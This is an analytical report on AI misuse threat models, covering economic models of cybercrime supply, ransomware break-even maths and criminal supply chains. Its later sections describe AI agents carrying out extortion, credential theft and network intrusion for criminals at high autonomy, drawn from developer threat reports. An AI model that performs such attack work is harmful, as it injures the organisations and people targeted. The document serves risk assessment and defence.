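# Profit-Driven Cybercriminals and Ideological Mass-Casualty Attackers in AI Threat Models

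## Attackers' motives as an input to AI threat models

An AI threat model sets out who could use an AI system to cause harm, by what steps, how often and with what damage. Security engineers have long written threat models for computer networks. AI developers and governments now write them for AI systems, mostly about cyberattacks and weapons meant to kill large numbers of people. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes threat modelling from the broader practice of risk modelling because a threat model implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. When there is an actor, the modeller has to make assumptions about what that actor wants.

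### From a capability score to an estimate of harm

Developers mostly measure their models' capabilities. They test a model with exam questions or hacking exercises, or compare how people perform with and without it, and they add safeguards if the result passes a threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this process doesn't measure risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a capability as a source of risk and only a proxy for real-world impact.

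An AI system can score perfectly on a test of one step in an attack without making the whole attack likely to succeed. If an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 3 times in 100. If AI makes one of those steps certain, the attack still fails about 94 times in 100. The test score also doesn't measure how many people will try. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much likelier an epidemic is if a trial finds that AI lets 10 per cent more science graduates complete a demanding laboratory task. The answer depends mostly on factors outside the laboratory.

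*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes two stages in getting from a capability score to an estimate of harm: scenario building and quantification. The modeller first lays out a plausible path from the capability to the damage, broken into steps, and then puts a number on each step. Using numbers makes the predictions testable. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm figures do not move, someone can go back and find the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the exercise is useful even before quantification, because it makes assumptions explicit. The attacker's motive is one such assumption, and it often goes unstated.

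### The four factors

Murray and colleagues build their estimates from four quantities, and most quantitative work on AI misuse follows some version of the same form:

**expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 1,000 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. Their attempt rate, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes, is 20,000 a year, and their expected harm is $100 million a year. Some modellers start from the attempt rate without splitting it into those two factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a yearly volume of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. It uses the same formula for cyberattacks, with harm measured in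 dollars, and biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties.

Expected harm is a long-run average. Cybercrime involves thousands of events, so its average is close to the harm in a typical year. Successful mass-casualty attacks are too rare for this to hold. If attackers made one attempt every two years, and each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and killing 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year, but nearly every year would have none.

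Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability, output or success that comes from using AI, compared with doing without it. AI can act on every term of the formula:

- People who lacked the skill for an attack may now be able to attempt one, which adds attackers.
- A group that automates its routine work can approach more victims in a year.
- A more convincing fraudulent message is likelier to work.
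- An attacker with better tools may take on richer or better-defended victims and do more damage each time.

Murray and colleagues define "volume uplift" as the attempt rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and "efficacy uplift" as the same ratio for the chance of success. Their cyber risk models multiply four factors, so a 50 per cent rise in each would make expected harm about five times as large. No single factor was the main driver in all of the models.

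An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the user. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks used a world without generative AI as its baseline. Giving the comparison group an ordinary search engine can considerably shrink a chatbot's measured effect. Uplift also varies by user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) holds that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but are still limited by their lack of expertise, whereas organised groups can turn the same information into working capacity. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a small gain may matter more in their hands.

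### Two kinds of attacker

A profit-driven attacker stops or changes target when an attack no longer pays. The extortion crew Cl0p is one such attacker. It became known for using ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, while also stealing the victim's files. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p now increasingly steals files without locking data. The change makes sense for a crew that wants money, because locking a company's systems takes work that is unnecessary if victims will pay without it.

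A mass-casualty attacker aims to kill many people because of an ideology, a belief or a grievance. The attacker may be one person or a group, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. A lack of money, time or competence can hinder such attackers, but they do not weigh what an attack requires against an expected return. A cheaper or easier method would not tempt someone who has no wish to kill strangers.

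Profit-driven cybercriminals and ideological mass-casualty attackers are a useful starting pair because they differ sharply in what would make them attack more often, though states and politically motivated hackers fit neither type well.

### What risk models record about attackers

Most existing schemes sort attackers by capacity and leave motive out. The commonest in cyber risk work is a five-level scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 to help AI companies judge whom they could keep from stealing their models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

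| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
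| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top priorities of the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

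The levels describe operations, so the same gang can run an OC2 attack on one victim and an OC3 attack on another. Each level includes the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledged that the scale combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single ranking, and that OC3 in particular is a mixture. That mixture is a serious problem for analysing motive, because an extortion crew and a well-funded terrorist organisation can both operate at OC3, although a fall in the price of hacking tools would affect them quite differently. Modellers still use the scale because it gives them a shared shorthand for skill and money. Murray and colleagues use it to label their scenarios, which range from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage. Anterola and colleagues rank biological attackers in a similar way, from novices with basic scientific training up to state programmes.

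Developers' own descriptions of attackers are patchier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. The start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low skilled" or "well-resourced", and several described no attacker at all. Nearly all the descriptions concern education, skill or resources. OpenAI came closest to describing motive, with "terrorists" for weapons and "professional hackers" for cyberattacks. Zhang proposes a profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make tests easier to compare, but all six attributes are also capacities, so a developer could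 complete the profile without knowing how many such people there are or whether a better AI system would produce more of them.

### How the attempt rate responds to cost

The supply elasticity of attacks, a measure from economics, is the percentage change in the number of attacks for a 1 per cent change in their cost. (The figure is technically negative because attacks rise when cost falls, but the minus sign is omitted here for simplicity.) At an elasticity of zero, the number of attacks stays the same however far the cost falls. At 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in cost increases attacks by about 1.5 per cent. Murray and colleagues describe a related mechanism in which a higher chance of success means less effort wasted on failures and more profit, which might draw in new attackers.

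The hypothesis is that this elasticity is high for cybercrime and low for biological and chemical attacks. If it is right, when AI makes attacks cheaper, both the number of cybercriminals and the attempts each one makes should rise strongly, while the number of people who try to kill thousands should rise little, or rise for reasons other than cost.

Either half could be false. Cybercrime may depend on something AI does not make cheaper, in which case low-cost hacking tools would change the volume of attacks less than their price suggests. And many people may have held back from attempting mass murder with a biological weapon only because it is too hard. The phrase "reasons other than cost" matters because the number of attackers is the number of people who are able to attack multiplied by the share of them who are willing. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, a large advance in AI assistance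 raises the number who are able about elevenfold, while the share who would try in a given year stays the same or doubles, depending on their training. Attempts therefore rise considerably even though hardly anyone's motives have changed.

Anterola and colleagues treat the extra cyberattacks that AI brings as a fraction of the existing number, and they warn that this may be too cautious. Once AI systems can run whole attacks on their own at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend more on what the systems can do than on how many criminals there are. For biological attacks, they use the same formula but leave the yearly number of attacks unspecified and examine only the chance of success in detail.

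### What goes wrong when a modeller copies the assumption

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new AI system halves the cost of an attack and raises its chance of success by a fifth, and that the elasticity is 1.5 for cybercrime and 0.1 for mass-casualty attacks. If the elasticity stays constant as the cost falls, halving the cost multiplies the number of attacks by 2 to the power of the elasticity, which is about 2.8 for cybercrime and 1.07 for mass-casualty attacks.

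| | Without the new system | Attempt rate held fixed | Elasticity of 0.1 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime, expected damage per year | $100 million | $120 million | $129 million | $339 million |
| Mass-casualty attacks, expected deaths per year | 50 | 60 | 64 | 170 |

On these assumptions, total cyber damage is $339 million and total deaths are 64 a year. A modeller could get both figures wrong even with a flawless capability test. One who is used to weapons risks, and so holds the number of attackers fixed, would estimate the added cyber damage at $20 million instead of $239 million. One who applies the criminal's elasticity to mass-casualty attacks would expect 120 extra deaths a year instead of 14.

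Cybercrime is large enough that modest errors of this sort can be expensive. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that it costs the world about $500 billion a year in losses, response and defence, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of that comes from many small incidents. Even WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that spread around the world in 2017, cost $10 billion according to high-end estimates. A 20 per cent rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, and criminals could cause it by doing more of what they already do. For mass-casualty attacks, there is no similar running total to check estimates against. A modeller who assumes one serious attempt every two years, when the true rate is one every twenty, overstates the risk tenfold and could take decades to find out.

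## How expected profit sets the number of cyberattacks

If attacks became cheaper, the increase in cybercrime would depend on how many attacks criminals now pass up because they would lose money on them. Economists have a standard model of that decision, and security researchers have adapted it to the internet.

### Crime as an economic choice

In the essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the average of how much a person values each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each one is. On this account, criminals may want the same things as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose from crime.

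If q is the chance of conviction, Y the gain from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and U the person's utility function, then:

**expected utility of an offence = q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)**

The supply of offences is the sum of everyone's decisions, and it falls when conviction becomes more likely, punishment becomes harsher, or legal work pays better. For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of conviction deters exactly as much as doubling the punishment. Someone who enjoys risk responds more to the chance of conviction. Becker reported that estimates for seven kinds of American felony usually showed a larger response to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model means that offenders, on balance, like risk.

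Becker let Y include psychological rewards, so the formula could in principle describe a person who kills for a cause. It would be of little practical use in that case because nobody could put a number on Y, whereas a ransom is much easier to estimate.

### The break-even condition

In Becker's formula the offender is sure of the gain and unsure only about the punishment. Cybercriminals are often unsure of both, since they may fail to break in, or the victim may refuse to pay. Let p be the chance of being paid and V the payoff. If the criminal is indifferent to risk, the expected profit from an attack is p × V, minus the cost of carrying it out, minus the expected punishment q × f, minus whatever the criminal could have earned by doing something else. Calling the last three items together c, the full cost, an attack is worth making if:

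**p × V > c, which is the same as V > c ÷ p**

The break-even value, c ÷ p, is the smallest payoff from a successful attack that covers the expected cost of trying. That cost includes legal risk. If each attack carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $1 million, legal risk adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each one.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that the gain in this condition must be averaged over all attacks, including failures, and that the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access to their computers into money. Both requirements are easy to overlook. Herley has written much of the work on why cybercrime is harder to profit from than it looks.

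Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, applied the condition to real prices. He estimated that a ransomware attack cost $4,200, made up of $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to victims' machines and $800 for a loader, a small program that installs the ransomware. Surveys at the time suggested that 54 per cent of attacks succeeded in locking data and 56 per cent of those victims paid, so p was about 30 per cent and the break-even ransom about $13,900. Average payments were between $170,000 and $312,000, or 12 to 22 times the break-even figure.

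Those margins are suspiciously high. At the lower figure, an attacker would make a profit of about $47,000 after spending $4,200, and a trade that profitable should attract newcomers until the profit shrinks. Galinkin's cost estimate doesn't include wages, and he deliberately leaves out arrest, asset seizure and sanctions, so the full cost must be considerably higher. Attackers may also be short of things they can't easily buy, such as experienced negotiators.

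### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people who use the internet take few precautions yet come to no harm in a typical year. Dinei Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), argue that attackers leave many weaknesses unexploited because an attack has to make money on average across everyone they try it on. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attack can therefore lose money overall even if many individual victims would have been profitable.

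Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the targets adds very little cost. A non-scalable attack needs effort for each target, so doubling the targets doubles the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling a 2010 conference that with scalable attacks, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

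Mass attacks can reach far more people than attacks tailored to each victim. Lecture slides on Herley's paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), illustrate this with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only just covered its costs, an attacker who spent one hour per victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money. Personalising the emails might raise the response 4.5-fold, but it would be profitable only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email, which is too little to pay for human labour.

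Attackers who spend time on each victim therefore have to pick victims worth far more than average. Most people are not worth that much, which protects them from this kind of attack. Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth.

AI could remove some of that protection. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write that attackers have always had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a few. A language model that reads each victim's files and adapts the attack makes it possible to tailor attacks on a large scale. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to a particular person using details about them. *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, by the non-profit CivAI, cites a study that found AI cut the cost of spear phishing by 90 per cent and multiplied the profit by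 up to 50 when the audience is large.

Carlini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to software. Finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people the attacker targets. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have mostly ignored obscure programs even though their security is worse. Allodi and Massacci built a model in which the fixed cost also makes mass attackers slow to adopt new exploits. It predicted that they would mostly use one flaw per version of a program and prefer flaws that are easy to attack, and a large dataset of real mass attacks supported both predictions. If AI lowers the fixed cost, attackers will probably use a wider range of flaws and move to new ones sooner.

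### Why scammers put people off

Target selection also explains why many email scammers mention Nigeria, even though the country's name is by now a warning sign and they could easily name another, such as Switzerland. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers the recipient a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites a catalogue of these emails in which 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money.

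Sending a scam email costs almost nothing. The work starts when someone replies, because the scammer then has to keep up a correspondence, sometimes by phone. That work is wasted if the person backs out without paying. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay. A more plausible email would produce more victims but less profit, because the scammer would also spend more time on people who never pay.

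Herley treats this as a problem of false positives. Let d be the share of people who would pay if pursued, G the net gain from each of them and C the loss on each person who wouldn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

**d × G > (1 − d) × C**

If 1 person in 100 would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from each person who pays is more than 99 times the loss on each person who doesn't. Otherwise the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, and will sometimes choose wrongly. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is 9 times the loss, and a scammer shown one good prospect and one bad one can tell which is which 90 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of people are good prospects, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82 per cent of those good prospects. If only 1 per cent are, the figure falls to 34 per cent, because pursuing the rest would mean too many conversations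 with people who won't pay. A tenfold fall in the number of good prospects therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

Suppose that, in the same example, AI takes over the correspondence and cuts the cost of a wasted conversation by 90 per cent, with good prospects still at 1 per cent. The scammer's best strategy is then to pursue about 80 per cent of the good prospects and 17 per cent of everyone else. Conversations rise about elevenfold but victims only about 2.4-fold, so counting attempts would greatly exaggerate the growth in harm. The emails should also become less ridiculous, since the scammer would have less need to deter poor prospects.

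### What a fall in cost does to the number of targets

In a hypothetical example, an attack's full cost to an extortion crew is $10,000 and the chance of payment is 5 per cent. The crew needs a ransom of $200,000 to break even, so it ignores any organisation likely to pay less.

When the cost of an attack falls, the number of additional organisations worth attacking depends on how many were just below the break-even value. Wealth and similar quantities often follow a power law, in which the number of targets worth at least V is proportional to 1 ÷ V^a. If a is 1, ten times as many organisations are worth at least $20,000 as are worth at least $200,000. If AI cuts the total cost of an attack by 90 per cent, the break-even value falls from $200,000 to $20,000 and the crew has ten times as many targets worth attacking.

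Some of the cost will probably not fall, however. Suppose $4,000 of the $10,000 covers things AI can't do for the crew, such as laundering the money and bearing the risk of prison. If AI cuts the other $6,000 by 90 per cent, the full cost falls to $4,600, the break-even value falls to $92,000, and there are only 2.2 times as many worthwhile targets as before. Even if AI cut the $6,000 to zero, there would be only 2.5 times as many.

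If the chance of payment also halves, to 2.5 per cent, because more victims have backups or refuse on principle, the break-even value goes back up to $184,000. The crew then has only 9 per cent more targets than it started with. The exponent changes these results a great deal:

| Change | Break-even value | Targets, exponent 0.5 | Targets, exponent 1 | Targets, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost falls by 90% | $20,000 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
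| Only the $6,000 falls by 90% | $92,000 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| The $6,000 falls by 90% and the chance of payment halves | $184,000 | 1.04 times | 1.09 times | 1.18 times |

A high exponent means that small targets far outnumber large ones, so lowering the line adds many targets. If criminals attack every target worth attacking, the exponent equals the supply elasticity with respect to full cost. The elasticity with respect to the cost of the work that AI can automate is smaller. In this example it starts at 60 per cent of the exponent, because that work makes up 60 per cent of the full cost, and it falls as the work gets cheaper and its share of the cost shrinks.

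Ten times as many attacks would bring in less than ten times as much money, because the added targets are all smaller than the old ones. Suppose the exponent is 1, 1,000 organisations are worth more than $200,000, and the largest is worth $200 million. Lowering the cutoff to $20,000 then adds 9,000 organisations but raises the crew's expected takings by only a third. Damage to victims would probably rise by more than that. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow points out that victims bear the costs of disruption, recovery and lawyers whether or not they pay a ransom.

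Averages also don't show how risky the business is. A crew that made 20 attacks at $10,000 each would spend $200,000 and still have a 36 per cent chance of never being paid. Herley makes the same argument about scammers. Someone with little capital can't afford a long run of failures, so they have to choose safer targets than the break-even condition requires. Cheaper attacks would help these small operators by lowering the break-even point and letting them survive more failures.

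### The ransomware supply chain

The worked example treats the crew as a single business that pays all the costs. Ransomware criminals mostly divide the work. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti ransomware group, describes the usual roles:

- **Operators**, typically salaried, write the ransomware and run the payment portal and the leak site, a web page where the group names victims who have not paid.
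- **Affiliates** break into networks, spread the ransomware and usually negotiate with the victim.
- **Access brokers** sell affiliates a way into a network that somebody has already compromised.

Money launderers then turn the proceeds into something the criminals can spend. The British National Cyber Security Centre considers it better to study this supply chain than particular strains of ransomware (*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*).

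Operators lease their software to affiliates for a share of the profits, as *Inside LockBit* (2025) explains of LockBit, one of the best-known groups. This spares affiliates the fixed cost of developing ransomware. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), the criminals' profit is the sum of the ransoms, less the cost of handling each one and a fixed cost of running the malware. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) uses a similar formula in which the attacker can also stay out and earn nothing. A beginner who had to pay the whole fixed cost might well stay out. An affiliate pays a commission instead, and owes nothing on attacks that fail. The commission raises the affiliate's break-even value. At 20 per cent, an affiliate with the costs in the worked example would need a ransom of $250,000 instead of $200,000.

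Affiliates can move between groups in search of better terms, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024), so operators have to compete for them. For the same reason, closing one group doesn't necessarily put its affiliates out of work.

Access to a victim's network is already cheap. The average advertised price was about $671 in 2025, according to a summary by the security training organisation SANS of research by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Even if AI made access free, a crew with a full cost of $10,000 would save only about 7 per cent. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to access brokers that year, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, compared with about $820 million in ransoms, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The comparison is rough because some buyers of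 access aren't ransomware crews and many crews get in without a broker, as Chainalysis cautioned in comments published by the news site BeInCrypto.

*Beyond the Hype*, published in 2026 by the London think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), presents the strongest challenge to the break-even model. It argues that ransomware groups already have more potential victims than they can use. When Cl0p exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and took data from over a thousand organisations at once, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims. If RUSI is right, many targets above the break-even line go unattacked because groups lack the people to work on them, and lowering the line doesn't increase the number of attacks.

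The model can account for this, because the cost of an attack includes what the criminal gives up to carry it out. For a crew with no spare time, the cost of extorting a small firm includes the ransom it could have collected from a larger one in the same hours. AI's effect on the number of attacks then depends on which tasks it speeds up. A crew like Cl0p would gain little from finding victims faster, but a tool that sorts stolen files or handles negotiations would let it extort more of the victims it already has.

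AI might also change the supply chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) observe that a chain of specialists is only as reliable as its weakest member. A gang that can replace an outside specialist with a language model depends on fewer strangers. Garg and Dev expect the market to end up with a few large organisations selling AI-based tools and services to many smaller gangs. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data to test it.

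### Ransomware and fraud

Ransomware crews depend on a fairly small number of large payments. Surnow lists $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Those are extreme cases, and the median payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. An attacker seeking payments of this size can profit even after days of skilled work on a victim. The main question is whether the victim is rich enough, which can be judged directly from the break-even value.

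Fraudsters take smaller sums from many more people. Because the payoffs are small and much alike, it is more useful to turn the condition round and ask what share of targets has to pay:

**p > c ÷ V**

If a scammer earns $1,000 from each victim and spends $20 of labour on each conversation, 1 conversation in 50 has to succeed for the scammer to break even. If AI cuts the labour to $2, 1 in 500 is enough. Lower costs let ransomware crews target smaller organisations and fraudsters target less gullible people.

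A ransomware victim sends cryptocurrency straight to the criminal, but banks can reverse most transfers made with a stolen password once they find the fraud. Herley explains that password thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive the stolen money, often without realising what it is, and forward it by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. The supply of mules limits how much thieves can take, which helps explain why criminals sell stolen passwords for a tiny fraction of the account balances. A tool that stole ten times as many passwords would not bring in ten times as much money unless the thieves could also find ten times as many mules.

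Cashing out may have become easier since Herley wrote. RUSI attributes the rise of ransomware partly to cryptocurrency, which gave criminals a cheap and reliable way to cash out. Other criminals can use it too. Specialist laundering networks have also grown. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). If ordinary fraudsters can use such networks, AI could reduce a larger share of their costs than Herley's examples imply.

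### What limits growth

So far, the chance of payment and the cost of laundering have been treated as fixed while the number of attacks increases. In practice, more attacks would probably change both.

Ransomware becomes less profitable if more victims refuse to pay. Halving the chance of payment raises the break-even value as much as doubling the cost. Galinkin calculated that, with his costs and success rates, ransomware would stop being profitable only if the share of affected victims who pay fell to between 2.5 and 4.6 per cent. The measured share in 2025 was about 28 per cent. But his threshold is very sensitive to the cost. With a full cost of $10,000 and a payoff of $60,000, it would be 31 per cent, so an attacker who expected only the median ransom would already be losing money. Galinkin considered off-site backups the most promising way to reduce payments. Insurance that covers the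 ransom does not have this effect because the attacker still gets paid.

In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, the most a victim will pay depends partly on whether the victim trusts the criminals to keep their word. RUSI notes that when British police disrupted LockBit in 2024, they found the group had kept data stolen from victims who had paid. If cheap tools bring in careless newcomers who take the money and never restore the files, victims will have less reason to pay any gang, including the more dependable ones.

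Defenders can use AI too. Garg and Dev expect it to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, reasoning that whichever side is behind has more to gain. Surnow argues, however, that large companies will get the best defensive models first and that many small firms won't be able to afford the models or the staff to run them. Cheaper attacks would already be pushing criminals towards smaller victims, and weaker defences would make those victims even more attractive.

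Competition erodes profits in several ways. Scalable attacks are conspicuous, so a successful one soon attracts imitators and countermeasures. Mass production also lowers the price of what criminals sell to each other, such as stolen passwords and hijacked computers, while the price of anything still scarce should rise. If extra demand for launderers raises the $4,000 in the worked example to $6,000, the full cost is $6,600 instead of $4,600. Because the launderers collect much of what AI saved, the number of worthwhile targets grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.2, assuming an exponent of 1.

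Arrests and sanctions add to the full cost through Becker's q × f. Investigators seized LockBit's servers and gained access to its internal systems, and several governments sanctioned its administrators and affiliates. Sanctions on a gang can also deter victims from paying, because paying may then be illegal. But enforcement may not keep up with a rise in attacks. If attacks rise tenfold and the police secure the same number of convictions, the chance of conviction per attack falls by 90 per cent, and a legal cost of $1,000 per attack becomes $100. AI cannot automate this part of the cost, but it would still fall because the police would have more criminals to chase.

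Criminals can also change their targets or methods when profits fall. RUSI argues that they rarely innovate while an existing method works, and do so mainly when defences or refusals to pay reduce their profits. Early extortionists moved from individuals to organisations because organisations could pay more. When victims restore their files from backups, criminals can threaten to publish the stolen copies instead. Resistance from victims might therefore reduce one kind of attack while giving criminals a stronger reason to experiment with AI.

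## Which costs of cybercrime AI lowers

An extortion crew has to find victims, break in, move through their networks, steal or lock their data, negotiate a payment and launder it. AI lowers the cost of some of these steps much more than others, which limits how far it can bring down the break-even value.

The evidence comes mainly from AI developers and from researchers who read criminal forums. Developers see what criminals do with their models, but they tend to publish the striking cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes its cases as notable rather than typical. Developers also see only part of each operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and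 sometimes use several models.

Forum data covers more ordinary offenders but misses groups that don't post. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. It focuses on the cybercrime underground and leaves out states and serious organised crime.

### From finding victims to cashing out

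Even before AI, criminals who scanned the internet for badly protected systems could find victims easily. AI lets them search more widely. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, automated a search of 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in the code. AI also helps attackers understand unusual systems, so running obscure software offers less protection than it did.

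A longer list of potential victims probably helps fraudsters more than ransomware crews, which may already have more targets than they can handle. Hughes and colleagues found the most disruption from AI in bulk work such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and writing the first messages in a scam. Criminals had already automated much of this work.

Criminals who use AI for break-ins mostly use it to prepare. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. This mainly saves skilled labour, since ready-made access to a company's network already sells for a few hundred dollars.

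Finding new software flaws costs far more, and that cost may now be falling too. IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had automated its search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. At least two of the group's members were undergraduates. An extortion crew could organise the same kind of search.

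Once inside an unfamiliar network, an attacker has to work out how it is organised and reach the valuable parts. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI to move between machines. But in one of Anthropic's later cases, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The human attackers often didn't understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI.

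Part of the difference is that Anthropic selected its most notable cases, but criminals' habits also seem to have changed. In the second half of the period that Guru and colleagues studied, the accounts asked for somewhat less help with building tools and more with exploring networks and extracting data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, exposed in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using AI in this way. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

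AI has also made it easier to write ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files. Jackson and colleagues mention criminals who were selling ransomware without knowing any cryptography. This helps established affiliates little, because they could already rent ransomware for a commission. They have more trouble working out what they have stolen. RUSI describes crews that copy entire databases but lack the staff, expertise and English to search them for anything valuable. A language model can do much of that searching. A group called FulcrumSec has used one to search stolen files for leverage while negotiating with a victim.

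Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case where AI did most of these jobs. A criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent, an AI system that can write and run software, to attack 17 organisations in a month and demand up to $500,000. The AI chose which data to steal and used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

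AI makes it easy to set a ransom and write a threatening note, but the attacker still needs the victim to pay. Many companies have a fixed policy on paying, and a new group has no record of keeping its word. AI can help fraudsters more at this stage, since much of their work is talking to victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

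AI seems to have changed cashing out the least. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja et al., 2026) examines about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments, up to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum. AI had spread quickly through the communities where people share tools, stolen data and methods, but had barely reached those concerned with carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Launderers may use AI without discussing it on a forum. But 72 per cent of users posted about only one stage of the business, which suggests that someone who learns fraud faster with AI will still have to find a specialist to launder the money.

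Automation may eventually reduce some of these costs too. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got the accounts through identity checks and kept them for later use.

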